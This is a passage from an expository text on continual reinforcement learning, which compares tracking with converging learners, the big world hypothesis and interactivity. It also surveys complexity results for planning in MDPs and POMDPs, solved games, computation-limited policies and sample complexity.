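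This is called tracking, as opposed to converging. It works only if the near future resembles the recent past, a property Koop (2008) calls temporal coherence in *Investigating Experience*. If the owner went to a random machine every minute, the rates she had just learned would rarely be the ones she needed next.

The view has its strongest support at the University of Alberta, where Sutton works. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) calls for agents that learn at every time step, more slowly about parts of the world that seem stable and faster when those parts start to change. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent defence. Four of the five researchers are at the University of Alberta, and the fifth, Aditya Ramesh, is at the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA.

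### Predicting black or white

Halpern and colleagues' automaton had to keep adjusting because its environment switched between good and bad. Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that tracking can beat every converging algorithm even when the environment's rules never change. Koop's thesis works through their main example in detail.

Twenty states form a ring, ten black and ten white, with each colour in one unbroken stretch. At every step, the agent either looks at the colour of its current state or moves at random to one of the two neighbouring states. It has to forecast the probability that a look will show black. Its only memory is a single number, w, which gives the forecast

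y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

The loss on each look is −log of the probability the agent gave to the colour it then saw. After each look, the agent adds α × (s − y) to w, where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size.

A converging agent gradually reduces its step size and ends up with the best constant forecast. This is 0.5, because the agent spends half its time in each region, and it costs log 2, or 0.69, per look. A tracking agent keeps its step size large. With α = 4 and w starting at 0, three looks at black followed by three at white go as follows:

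| Look | Forecast of black | Colour seen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | black | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | black | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.92 | black | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.94 | white | 2.85 |
| 5 | 0.27 | white | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.11 | white | 0.12 |

The total loss is about 4.2, which is no better than forecasting 0.5 six times. The tracker incurs a large loss at each change of colour and makes up for it only if the agent then sees the same colour for long enough. On this ring, one move in ten changes the colour on average. An agent that looks on 80 percent of its steps therefore gets about 40 looks for each change, and one that looks on 20 percent gets 2.5.

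Koop simulated the tracker for three such frequencies, and the table gives its loss per look, with the best step size she tried. The last column gives the calculated loss of a simpler agent, which has one bit of memory and always assigns a fixed probability of 98, 94 or 87 percent to seeing the last colour again.

| Share of steps spent looking | Constant forecast | Tracker | Last colour seen |
|---|---|---|---|
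| 80% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The simpler agent does at least as well as the tracker, although its rule never changes. The example therefore shows that an agent should respond to its recent past, which it can do either by learning or by following a fixed rule with a memory. Koop would answer that the tracker exploits the layout of the ring without anyone programming it in, whereas the designer of the simpler agent must know that the colours come in long stretches and how often they change.

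The tracker needs a suitable step size. If α is very small, its forecast stays near 0.5. If α is 64, one look at black raises w from 0 to 32. If the next look is at white, the loss is 32, as much as the constant forecast accumulates over 46 looks. An agent can also learn the step size from experience. Sutton and colleagues report that this greatly improved long-term performance on the ring but made little difference in a similar problem where converging was the right approach.

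Koop also tested a tracker whose memory fades between looks, so that w drifts back towards 0 and the forecast towards 0.5. Fading clearly reduced the loss of the agent that looked on 20 percent of its steps, whose last observation was often out of date, but it did not help the agent that looked on 80 percent.

### Learning one game at a time

The second test was Go on a five-by-five board. David Silver's program RLGO estimates the chance of winning from learned weights for small patterns of stones. A converging version learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself before each game of the match. A tracking version began each game with small random weights, and before every move it simulated 10,000 games from the current position.

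A stone in the centre is usually strong on such a small board, so the converging version gave it a high weight. In one position Koop describes, Black wins only by playing in the corner, which makes a group of stones safe from capture. The tracking version found this move because it learned what mattered in that particular game.

The tracking version won 62.5 percent of 200 games when both versions used patterns of a single point, and 86.5 percent when they used patterns of up to three by three points. Its training took less than half as much computing time. Koop found it slightly surprising that the advantage grew with the number of patterns, since tracking should matter most when memory is scarce. She suggests that single-point patterns may have been too crude even for the tracking version to find the best moves.

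The match also gave the tracking version an advantage that has little to do with memory. It spent time studying each position before moving, while the converging version played the move with the highest value under its final weights. Part of the result may therefore show only that an agent should think about its current decision before acting.

Silver later combined the two methods on a nine-by-nine board. Against the weakest setting of another program, GnuGo, the long-term weights alone won 5 percent of games, the short-term weights alone won 18 percent, and the two together won 32 percent. The combined program won 57 percent of 200 games against GnuGo at full strength when it simulated ten times as many games per move. This program, the best of these agents, kept learning during play, but its long-term weights, which held general knowledge, did not change.

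### Defining a problem in which learning never ends

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), David Abel and colleagues define what it means for an agent to stop learning. The designer chooses a set of base behaviours, which are fixed rules for acting. An agent stops learning if, from some step onward, it acts exactly as one of these rules would. A problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents for it ever stops learning.

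A small MDP does not meet this definition if the base behaviours are the policies that choose an action from the current state. One of those policies is optimal, so an agent can find it, keep it and still be among the best agents.

If the base behaviours for the ring are the constant forecasts, a one-number agent that settles on any of them does worse than a tracker, so the problem is continual. If they also include the rule of predicting the last colour seen, an agent can settle on that rule and do as well as Koop's trackers. The definition makes the claim precise, but whether an agent needs to learn forever depends partly on what the designer counts as a finished rule.

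Saurabh Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that the existing simulators for testing continual learners change in unnatural ways and do not make the agent properly small relative to its world. They propose two requirements for better ones: the agent's finite capacity must limit how well it can do, and any agent that stops learning must do worse than it could. The ring meets the first requirement only for agents with little memory, because an agent that can store a probability for each of the twenty states would gain almost nothing from more memory.

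### An agent made of cells

The simplest way to make an agent small is to limit its memory, computing time or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to measure, and may reduce the benefit of giving an agent more capacity. They propose instead to place the agent inside its environment, so that the environment stays larger than the agent however much the agent grows.

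Their main example of such an environment is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each either black or white. At every step, the same rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. With the right starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation that a computer can.

An agent in this world is a finite block of cells. Some cells are its inputs, some are its outputs, and the rest hold its internal state, which corresponds to an ordinary agent's memory and learned parameters. The grid's own rule updates these cells, so the agent needs no separate program. Lewandowski and colleagues use the grid only to show that an environment can carry out every computation while following one local rule throughout. They do not suggest building agents this way. Their proofs concern the limits an agent would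 face in any such environment.

The first limit is on what the agent can see. To predict one cell of the Game of Life one step ahead, an observer needs to know a three-by-three block of cells. To predict it a hundred steps ahead, the observer needs a 201-by-201 block, or 40,401 cells. A small agent sees only the cells at its edge, so Lewandowski and colleagues can treat its situation as a POMDP with infinitely many states.

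The second limit is on what the agent can do. With ten two-valued cells for its internal state, it has 1,024 possible states. Like Neyman's automata, it must therefore start repeating itself within 1,024 steps if its input stays the same.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues then give the agent an unusual goal. The algorithmic complexity of a sequence, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They define interactivity as

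K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour),

where behaviour means the agent's observations and actions over a chosen number of steps. Interactivity is high when the future is complicated but the past makes it predictable. Suppose an agent outputs one bit per step for a million steps and its observations stay constant:

| Future actions | K alone | K given the past | Interactivity |
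|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| New coin tosses | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | near 0 |
| A replay of a million earlier coin tosses | about 1,000,000 | near 0 | about 1,000,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's ability to continually adapt its behaviour. They call this a thesis and describe it as speculative and philosophical. The last row gives a reason to doubt it, because a machine that played one random recording over and over would score about as high as any agent of its size could, yet it would never adapt to anything.

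Their first theorem states that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity, C. In outline,

αC − c < highest interactivity ≤ C + c,

where α is a fraction below 1 and c does not depend on the agent. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to simulate a smaller agent. It goes through all the futures that the smaller agent could produce and picks the one with the best combination of complexity and predictability. The theorem implies that an agent can always use extra capacity to increase its interactivity.

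The upper bound relies on the idea that an agent's behaviour cannot be more complex than the agent itself. But behaviour includes observations, which come from the environment. A tiny agent watching a long, complicated signal that keeps repeating would have high interactivity even though it could not store the signal. The bound therefore seems to need a further assumption, such as that the agent's actions determine everything it observes.

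### Whether an agent with an ordinary goal should keep learning

No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues also define a version of interactivity that an agent can estimate. The agent has two copies of a predictor of its own future behaviour, one frozen and one that continues to learn. Its score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the squared errors over the next ten steps total 50 and 20, the score is 30. A high score requires behaviour that the agent cannot yet predict but can learn to predict.

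The second theorem states that an agent seeking to maximise this score is limited by its capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning, which are Kumar and colleagues' two requirements. The proof of the second part has two cases. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, its actions form a regular pattern that the predictor could learn completely, and the score would again fall to zero.

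The first half of this argument follows from the definition. The score is the benefit of continuing to learn, so an agent with that benefit as its goal has to keep learning. The second half holds only if the predictor can learn the pattern. The ring of black and white states follows fixed rules, yet a predictor with one number can never learn it completely and benefits from updating forever. A fixed policy could in principle cause a limited predictor the same kind of difficulty.

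Lewandowski and colleagues also prove a version for the agent made of cells, where an agent has stopped learning only if its internal state never changes again. This condition is much stronger than the usual one. An owner who has finished learning her machine's breakdown rate can still remember how many flawed parts she has just seen, but a frozen agent cannot remember anything. The machine that replays a recording must track its position, so by this standard it is still learning. The proof shows that an agent without working memory is limited, which was already clear from POMDPs.

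The theorem is also not about reward. The owner of a single visible machine loses nothing if she stops learning once she knows she should always repair it. Her behaviour is simple, so her interactivity is low. An owner who wanted high interactivity would run and repair the machine in the most complex pattern she could learn to predict, whatever it cost her.

Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a certain level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour with an equal or lower level, including the behaviour that earns the most reward. Even if this is true, the agent may not find that behaviour in a reasonable time. For example, Kosoy's 30-bit password is very simple by this measure but takes very long to find by trial and error.

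For ordinary goals, the argument for endless learning has to rest on examples like the ring and the Go program, where researchers measured prediction error and games won. It also needs the premise that the best policy is too large for the agent to store, which can be false even when the world is much larger than the agent. A thermostat is far smaller than the house whose heating it controls, but a fixed rule works well because the right action depends only on the temperature. According to the big world hypothesis, the premise is true of many important problems, but no theorem about interactivity can establish this.

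### An experiment without an environment

Lewandowski and colleagues tested learning algorithms on an agent that observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. The agent's policy is a neural network that takes the latest action and produces the next one. A linear predictor forecasts the discounted sum of future actions. Before acting, the agent simulates ten actions and compares the errors of two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning. It then adjusts the policy slightly to increase the difference between the errors, takes an action and updates the predictor.

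They compared two kinds of policy network. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, so the layers together still compute a linear function. A ReLU network also replaces negative numbers with zero between layers, so it can compute many more functions. In both, a final step kept the actions within a limited range.

The linear networks sustained their interactivity. Their actions formed slowly changing waves that a fixed linear model could predict for a short time and a learning one indefinitely. Deeper linear networks reached much higher interactivity, and wider ones slightly higher. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure.

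More expressive networks did worse, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lost some of their ability to learn. They also note that their method can make learning unstable, because calculating each adjustment over ten simulated actions makes training a network of four layers, the most they used, like training one of forty. This may account for part of the difference. The experiment also has no external task, so it cannot show whether linear networks would earn more reward.

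### When a network loses the ability to learn

In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. This differs from forgetting, where new learning overwrites old knowledge. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard deep networks on long series of tasks. The networks gradually became worse at learning, until they did no better than a shallow network.

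One cause is that units in a ReLU network can get stuck. Suppose a unit outputs x − 5 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and training has changed the earlier layers so that x now always lies between 0 and 1. The unit then outputs 0 for every input, even if its weights change slightly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the effect a small change would have on the error, so it leaves this unit's weights as they are. As more units get stuck, the network has fewer left to learn with. A linear unit has no such flat region, which may be one reason linear networks are better at continuing to learn.

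Dohare and colleagues found that continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values preserved plasticity. But resetting units can destroy useful knowledge, since a unit idle for a month may matter again when the owner returns to an earlier hall. Until a learning method can preserve both plasticity and useful knowledge, freezing a trained network or occasionally training a new one may give better results than continual learning, even in a world where the best possible agent would never stop learning.

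## Do structure and faster machines bring the optimum within reach?

The owner of three hundred machines cannot run value iteration over 10^90 joint states, but she may still be able to find an optimal policy. The worst-case hardness results don't rule out that her factory has some regularity that lets an algorithm skip most of the work, or that she might only need to wait for a faster computer.

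### Independence, abstraction and decomposition

Boutilier and colleagues describe a planning problem by its features instead of listing its states, and look for algorithms that exploit the structure this exposes. Their office robot example has 400 states, so a full table of one action's effects has 160,000 entries. But most actions affect only a few features. Apart from chance events such as new mail, delivering coffee changes only whether the robot has coffee and whether the user is still waiting for it. The effect depends on those two facts and the robot's location, which together have 20 combinations, so a table with 20 rows describes the action.

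Abstraction means leaving out features that don't matter. If only coffee earns a reward, the planner can ignore the mail and the laboratory and solve a problem with 20 states. It can also ignore features that matter a little, with a known limit on the lost reward. If tidiness is worth at most 0.02 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, a robot that never tidies loses at most 0.2 in total.

Decomposition means solving parts of a problem separately and then combining the solutions. The robot's coffee problem has 20 states, its mail problem 20 and its tidying problem 25, for a total of 65 instead of 400. The solutions are hard to combine because each was worked out as if the robot had nothing else to do, and the robot cannot be in the coffee room and the laboratory at once.

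In the factory, a single repairer serves all the machines. In the 1970s, John Gittins showed how to solve a similar problem optimally if the parts that the agent ignores stay as they are. The planner calculates an index for each part separately, and the agent always works on the part with the highest index. A neglected machine can break, so this theorem does not cover the factory. Peter Whittle proposed an index for such cases in 1988, but following it is not always optimal. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that the general problem is PSPACE-hard. The general problem allows each machine many states, so their proof does not settle the case in which each machine is either working or broken.

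A problem with a short description may not have a short solution. Suppose the three hundred machines stand in a row, each one is more likely to break if the one before it is broken, and only the last one earns anything. One line per machine is enough to describe this problem. With one step to go, the value depends only on the last machine. With two steps to go, it depends on the last two, and with three hundred, it depends on all of them. The value function may then need a separate number for each of the 2^300 states, even though each machine depends directly on at most one other.

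### Sampling instead of listing

In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng found a way to plan without listing the states. Their method, sparse sampling, needs a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state and a reward. The agent plans only for its current state. It runs the simulator C times for each of its k actions, and repeats this from every simulated state until it has looked H steps ahead. It then works backwards through the tree, averaging over the samples and choosing the best action at each state.

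The tree has about (kC)^H branches, regardless of the number of states. The reason is the same as in opinion polling, where the sample needed for a given accuracy hardly depends on the size of the population.

The number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten actions and ten samples of each, which is far fewer samples than the proof requires, looking five steps ahead takes about 10^10 calls. Looking 44 steps ahead, which guarantees an error below 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, would take about 10^88 calls, so the owner would gain almost nothing over listing her 10^90 states. Sparse sampling is useful when the agent has few actions and little need to look far ahead.

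Kearns and colleagues also proved that if a planner learns about the problem only by calling the simulator, the number of calls it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the horizon. Their hard case resembles Kosoy's password in that only one of 2^H action sequences leads to a reward. A planner that could read the simulator's code might find the reward at once. Otherwise it needs hints along the way, and many practical planners rely on such hints. Monte Carlo tree search, which the strongest Go programs use, spends most of its samples on moves that already look promising.

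### When observations are informative

The simplest hardness proof for hidden states uses an agent that sees nothing. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, consider agents whose every observation carries some information about the state. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′ about the state,

‖ O(b) − O(b′) ‖ ≥ γ × ‖ b − b′ ‖,

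where O(b) gives the probabilities of the possible observations under belief b, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute differences. (This γ is not a discount factor.) A sensor that reports the true state half the time, and a random state otherwise, halves every difference, so it has γ = 1/2. The condition restricts only the sensors. An engineer can often buy a better sensor but can seldom change how the system itself behaves.

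Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard even when any two states produce different patterns of observations, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time. An agent may still be unable to distinguish mixtures of states. Suppose each state gives one of two signals with equal probability: 1 or 2 in state A, 3 or 4 in B, 1 or 3 in C, and 2 or 4 in D. An agent that believes "A or B, equally likely" expects the same signals as one that believes "C or D, equally likely".

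Their algorithm works because informative observations make old information unimportant. Imagine two observers who see the same events, one starting with the correct belief and the other with no idea of the state. After t steps, the expected difference between their beliefs is at most

(1 − γ⁴)^t × S,

where S is the number of states. The agent can therefore forget the distant past and plan from recent history alone. This gives an epsilon-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time for any fixed γ.

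The guarantee is still very weak at realistic sizes. With 100 states and γ = 1/2, the bound falls below 0.1 only after 108 steps. With two actions and 100 possible observations, there are about 10^248 histories of that length. Real agents may forget much faster than the bound guarantees.

The method of Dobson and colleagues requires only that the agent can guess the state correctly from the latest observation with a fixed probability ρ. If ρ is 1/2, the probability that at least one of the last ten guesses is right is above 99.9 percent. The agent could work forward to the present from the last correct guess, but it does not know which guess that was. It therefore keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess, which is a much smaller summary than the full history. The four-state example meets this condition with ρ = 1/2, because every signal leaves only two possible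 states. A planner can calculate the best ρ for a given sensor in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

A robot whose camera narrows its position to a few places would plausibly satisfy the condition. So would the owner of a single hidden machine, since the quality of a part correctly indicates the machine's state 90 percent of the time. But if she has n such machines, the chance of guessing all their states correctly is 0.9^n, which is about 4 percent for thirty machines and 2 × 10^−14 for three hundred. The exponent in the running time grows in proportion to 1/ρ, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as machines are added, even without counting the time needed to list all their combined states.

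### Classes in which the computation can finish

Planning over an infinite horizon without discounting is undecidable in general. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, look for exceptions among agents that are certain to learn the exact state again and again. In the stricter version of their condition, every move has some chance of revealing the state it leads to. To decide whether a policy can achieve a goal with probability 1, the planner then only has to track the set of possible states, not how likely each one is. There are finitely many such sets, so the computation always ends, but N states give 2^N − 1 of them, and the problem is EXP-complete.

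Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelations are common in practice but leave testing this to future work. Their algorithm can also help when the condition fails. A planner can add a small chance of revelation to any POMDP and solve the easier problem that results. If no policy is certain to succeed in the easier problem, none is certain to succeed in the original, but finding one that is certain to succeed doesn't show whether the original has one too.

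*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) extends this approach to average reward. Its main example is a system in which each variable has its own sensor, which reports either the exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently, there is always some chance that they all work at once. The theorem still applies with three hundred sensors that each work 90 percent of the time, even though they all work at once only about once in 50 trillion steps.

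An algorithm can then approximate the best average reward, and an engineer could use it to find out whether better sensors would be worth their price. But this approximation problem is also EXP-complete, even if the engineer accepts an error of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) consider agents that never lose track of the state once they know it, because the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. This could describe a doctor treating a patient whose visible condition changes but whose underlying illness does not. Conservation biologists use similar models when they are unsure which of several descriptions of a population is correct.

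For these problems, an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a goal to any desired accuracy. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can even distinguish a best chance above 2/3 from one below 1/3. The problem facing the owner of a hidden machine does not belong to the first group, because her machine can break without any certain sign.

### Solved games and superhuman play

Games give some idea of how far exact methods can go on problems people already cared about. A game is weakly solved when someone has a strategy that guarantees the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent.

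| Game | Legal positions, roughly | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | draw (proved in 2007) |
| Othello | 10^28 | draw (claimed in 2023) |
| Chess | 5 × 10^44 | unknown |
| Go on the full board | 2 × 10^170 | unknown |

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta worked on checkers from 1989 to 2007. They first calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions, and then searched from the opening until they reached those positions. To prove that a player can avoid losing, a program has to find only one good move at each of that player's turns, though it has to consider every reply by the opponent. The proof therefore took about 10^14 calculations, far fewer than the number of possible positions in checkers.

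Hiroki Takizawa announced the Othello result in a preprint. The result depends on a very large computation by a modified version of an existing Othello program. An error in that program could undermine the result, and an independent repetition of the computation would make it more secure.

Researchers have calculated perfect play for all chess endings with up to seven pieces, which cover about 4 × 10^14 positions. Nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position. Researchers have also solved Go on very small boards, including the five-by-five board that Koop used, but not on the full-size board.

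Programs became stronger than people at all of these games without needing a solution. The checkers program Chinook won a world title in 1994, thirteen years before checkers was solved. Programs beat the world champions at Othello and chess in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. An agent can evidently be very useful without an optimal policy.

Beating people does not show that a program is close to optimal. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. The adversary played poorly by ordinary standards but won more than 97 percent of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts then learned its strategy and used it to beat top programs. KataGo excelled in normal play but still handled some unusual positions badly. A strategy that solved the game would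 have no such weakness.

Deciding who wins at checkers or chess on an n-by-n board is EXP-complete, but ordinary eight-by-eight checkers was small enough to solve. All four games are also easier than most practical tasks in some respects, since both players see the whole board, the rules are exact, and a program can simulate a move with very little computation.

### What a thousandfold speedup buys

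How much a faster computer helps depends on how the number of steps planning takes grows with the problem size n. The table shows the largest n a planner can handle with a trillion steps, and with a thousand times as many.

| Steps needed | Largest n with 10^12 steps | Largest n with 10^15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| n^(log₂ n) | 79 | 133 |
| 1.01^n | 2,776 | 3,471 |
| 2^n | 39 | 49 |
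| 2^(2^n) | 5 | 5 |

If each added variable doubles the computing time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle about ten more variables. The owner who can plan for thirty machines today could then plan for forty. To reach three hundred by the same method, she would need 270 doublings of computing power, which would take 540 years at one doubling every two years. For sparse sampling with ten actions and ten samples, the thousandfold speedup adds one and a half steps of look-ahead.

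At these sizes, an exponential algorithm with a small base, such as 1.01^n, does much better than a quasipolynomial one. A better algorithm can also help more than any plausible computer. Chess has about 10^24 times as many positions as checkers, or 80 doublings, but a proof might need only a tiny fraction of those positions.

### Tasks that reward more computing time

The hardness results concern the computation needed to find a policy, but running a policy can also take a lot of computation. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* that for some tasks, a policy with too little computing time per decision can't do well, no matter how it was found.

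In the Policy Hierarchy Theorem, a policy is a program that reads the state as a string of n bits and chooses one of two actions. Given two time limits, t(n) and g(n), where g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n), there is always an MDP that has an optimal policy running in about t(n) steps, while every policy limited to g(n) steps is arbitrarily worse. For example, some task has an optimal policy that takes on the order of n³ steps, and every policy limited to n² steps is arbitrarily worse.

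The proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem, a classic result of complexity theory, and uses a task designed to make fast policies contradict themselves:

- Each state consists of the code of some program M, followed by a 1 and a string of zeros.
- The correct action is the opposite of the one M would choose in that very state, if M answers within the time allowed.
- A policy with enough time can simulate M and do the opposite. The simulation takes longer than running M directly, which is why the theorem needs a gap between the two limits.
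- A fast policy is itself one of the programs M. When it meets a state that contains its own code and enough zeros, it must choose the wrong action, because the correct one is by definition whatever it does not do.

Each episode lasts one step, so the difficulty has nothing to do with looking ahead. It lies entirely in working out the right action.

The "arbitrarily worse" result is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof guarantees a mistake only when the state contains the policy's own code. If programs can have up to 100 bits, which is probably too few for the proof to work, such a state comes up about once in 2.5 × 10^30 episodes. The average loss becomes large only because the task's designer can make the penalty as large as she likes. If the penalty were 1, the guaranteed loss would be about 4 × 10^−31 per episode.

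The theorem therefore shows that such tasks exist, but not that they arise in practice. Driving and machine repair do not require an agent to contradict its own code. They might require long computation for other reasons, but showing this would require a separate argument. The theorem also assumes that a policy computes each action from the current state alone, so it does not cover agents that store partial results between decisions.

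A second theorem, on generalisation, uses an MDP in which each correct action removes one zero from the end of the state, and the agent earns a reward only when none are left. A fast policy can perform perfectly on a finite set of short training tasks by memorising the answers but still fail on infinitely many longer tasks.

### Thirty-one tasks with a repeating network

Ghugare and colleagues also tested whether trained agents benefit from more computation. They built a network that passes its input through the same block several times, so it can compute for longer without more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They tried it on 31 tasks, including moving boxes on a grid, navigating mazes, controlling a simulated robot arm and playing Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours.

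On the hardest box-moving and robot-arm tasks, ten passes improved performance up to tenfold over a single pass. The navigation tasks gained little, and on most of the grid puzzles performance peaked at five passes. On Lights Out with a four-by-five grid, the ten-pass network solved 72 percent of the training puzzles. An ordinary feedforward network of similar size solved 1.6 percent, and a deep residual network with about five times as many parameters solved 0.3 percent. The difference was much smaller on a task with four boxes, where the repeating network reached 99.6 percent and the residual network 98.8 percent. The repeating network also outperformed the residual network on most tests with tasks longer than those in training.

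Ghugare and colleagues tested whether a five-pass agent does better only because it collects better training data. They trained one on data that a one-pass agent had gathered, and it still did far better than the one-pass agent. Most of the benefit therefore came from using more computation to learn from the same experience.

The results depend on the design of the repeated block as well as the amount of computation. The residual network used about twice as much computation as the repeating one and still did worse. Putting ordinary residual blocks inside the loop also removed most of the benefit of repetition.

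An ordinary program can solve the four-by-five Lights Out puzzle as twenty equations in twenty unknowns, because the order of the presses makes no difference and pressing a switch twice cancels out. The failures on Lights Out therefore don't show that the puzzle needs much computing time. The experiment shows which solutions a given network learns, not which solutions a time limit allows, which is the subject of the Policy Hierarchy Theorem.

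### Whether the world grows with the computer

Javed and Sutton expect the big world hypothesis to remain true however fast computers become. As computing gets cheaper, sensors also improve, so an agent has more data to process. Other agents and computers in the world benefit from the same progress. If a trading program gets a faster processor, its rivals do too, and a full model of its market would have to include all of them.

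The best reply is that an agent needs to model only what affects its decisions, and the amount it must model need not grow. The checkers board stayed the same size between 1989 and 2007, while computers became fast enough to solve the game. More data can also make planning easier. A better camera produces more numbers per second, but it may reveal a state that the old camera left uncertain, and planning takes far less computation when the state is visible.

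Even when rivals improve, the optimal policy does not always change. The checkers solution guarantees at least a draw against any opponent, however powerful its computer. This guarantee depends on fixed rules and on one side's loss being the other's gain. Trading meets neither condition, because rivals can invent new strategies and products, so last year's best policy may lose money this year.

Javed and Sutton's argument is therefore strongest for tasks in which other agents keep changing which actions are good, and weakest for tasks with a fixed boundary. The owner's factory could be either kind of task. Buying a faster computer doesn't add machines to the factory, but if she uses the savings to build a second factory, each new machine doubles the number of joint states again.

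## Does learning from experience avoid the difficulty?

The hardness results for planning concern programs that compute a policy from a model. Other programs learn a policy from experience, and some of them play Go better than any person. Learning requires two separate resources, experience and the computing time to turn it into a policy.

In the worst case, learning takes at least as much computing time as planning. If a program could quickly learn a good policy in every environment of a given kind, anyone with a model of such an environment could plan quickly by running the program in a simulation. Simulation often takes little computation even when planning is hard. For example, simulating one step of three hundred machines takes about three hundred random draws.

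### The experience needed when every state is listed

Suppose an MDP has S states and A actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it can query a simulator from any state, as sparse sampling does. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs to find an epsilon-optimal policy with high probability is

S × A / ( ε² × (1 − γ)³ ).

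*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a lower bound for every algorithm that must succeed in every MDP of the given size. Thirty machines have 2^30 joint states. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives 100,000 samples for each of 2.1 billion state-action pairs, or about 2 × 10^14 in total. Collecting them would take almost seven million years at one sample per second, or almost seven years with a simulator that produced a million per second.

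The factor S × A appears because samples from one state-action pair may carry no information about another. The factor 1/ε² is usual in statistics, where halving the error takes about four times as many samples. The cube of the horizon is less obvious, but a simple example shows where it comes from. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks for good, and it breaks with probability 0.1 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is about 5.3, and estimating that value with a typical error of 0.1 takes about 5,600 observations. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the machine breaks with probability 0.01, the same accuracy takes about 6.2 million observations. The horizon is ten times as long in the second case, and the number of observations is about a thousand times as large.

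A simple method comes close to this bound. The learner samples every pair equally often, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that no method that fixes its sample sizes in advance can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. That constant may be very large. For 2^30 states, three actions (the fewest their lower bound covers) and a 5 percent chance of failure, their theorems put the number of samples needed between about 10^11 and 10^19.

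*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) was the first paper to claim matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate the value of each action. Zurek and Chen report gaps in a 2013 version of the lower bound's proof. The dispute affects only a logarithmic factor, since Zurek and Chen also list a 2020 lower bound by other researchers with the same dependence on S, A, ε and γ.

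An ordinary agent has no simulator that it can start in any state. It has to reach a state before it can learn about it, so it may need far more experience than the formula suggests, as in the extreme case of Kosoy's password.

Known structure can greatly reduce the amount of experience needed. If the owner of thirty machines knows that they break independently, she has only thirty breakdown rates to estimate, and she can watch all the machines at once. After a few thousand steps, she would know each rate to within about 0.01. She would then have a good model of her factory, but she would still have to plan with it.

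### An agent with a short life

Most theorists judge a learner by whether its policy is epsilon-optimal with high probability after a polynomial number of steps, a standard called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct"). Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, objects that agents designed to meet this standard often explore for so long that they earn little reward for much of their lives. Researchers commonly tune the agents' settings until they perform well in tests, but then the guarantee no longer holds. In many problems, the agent may not live long enough to get close to the optimum.

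Kawaguchi therefore compares the agent with the best it could do after h more samples of each state-action pair. Suppose a cheap repair works half the time, but it failed both times the owner tried it, so she estimates its chance of success at 0. One more trial could raise her estimate to at most 1/3, and two more could raise it to the correct value, 1/2. For each pair, Kawaguchi takes the model closest to the truth among those that h more samples could produce, and calculates the optimal value in that model. The agent has to come within epsilon of that value. If h = 0, the owner can meet this standard without trying the cheap repair again, but if h = 2, she has to do about as well as someone who knows its true chance of success.

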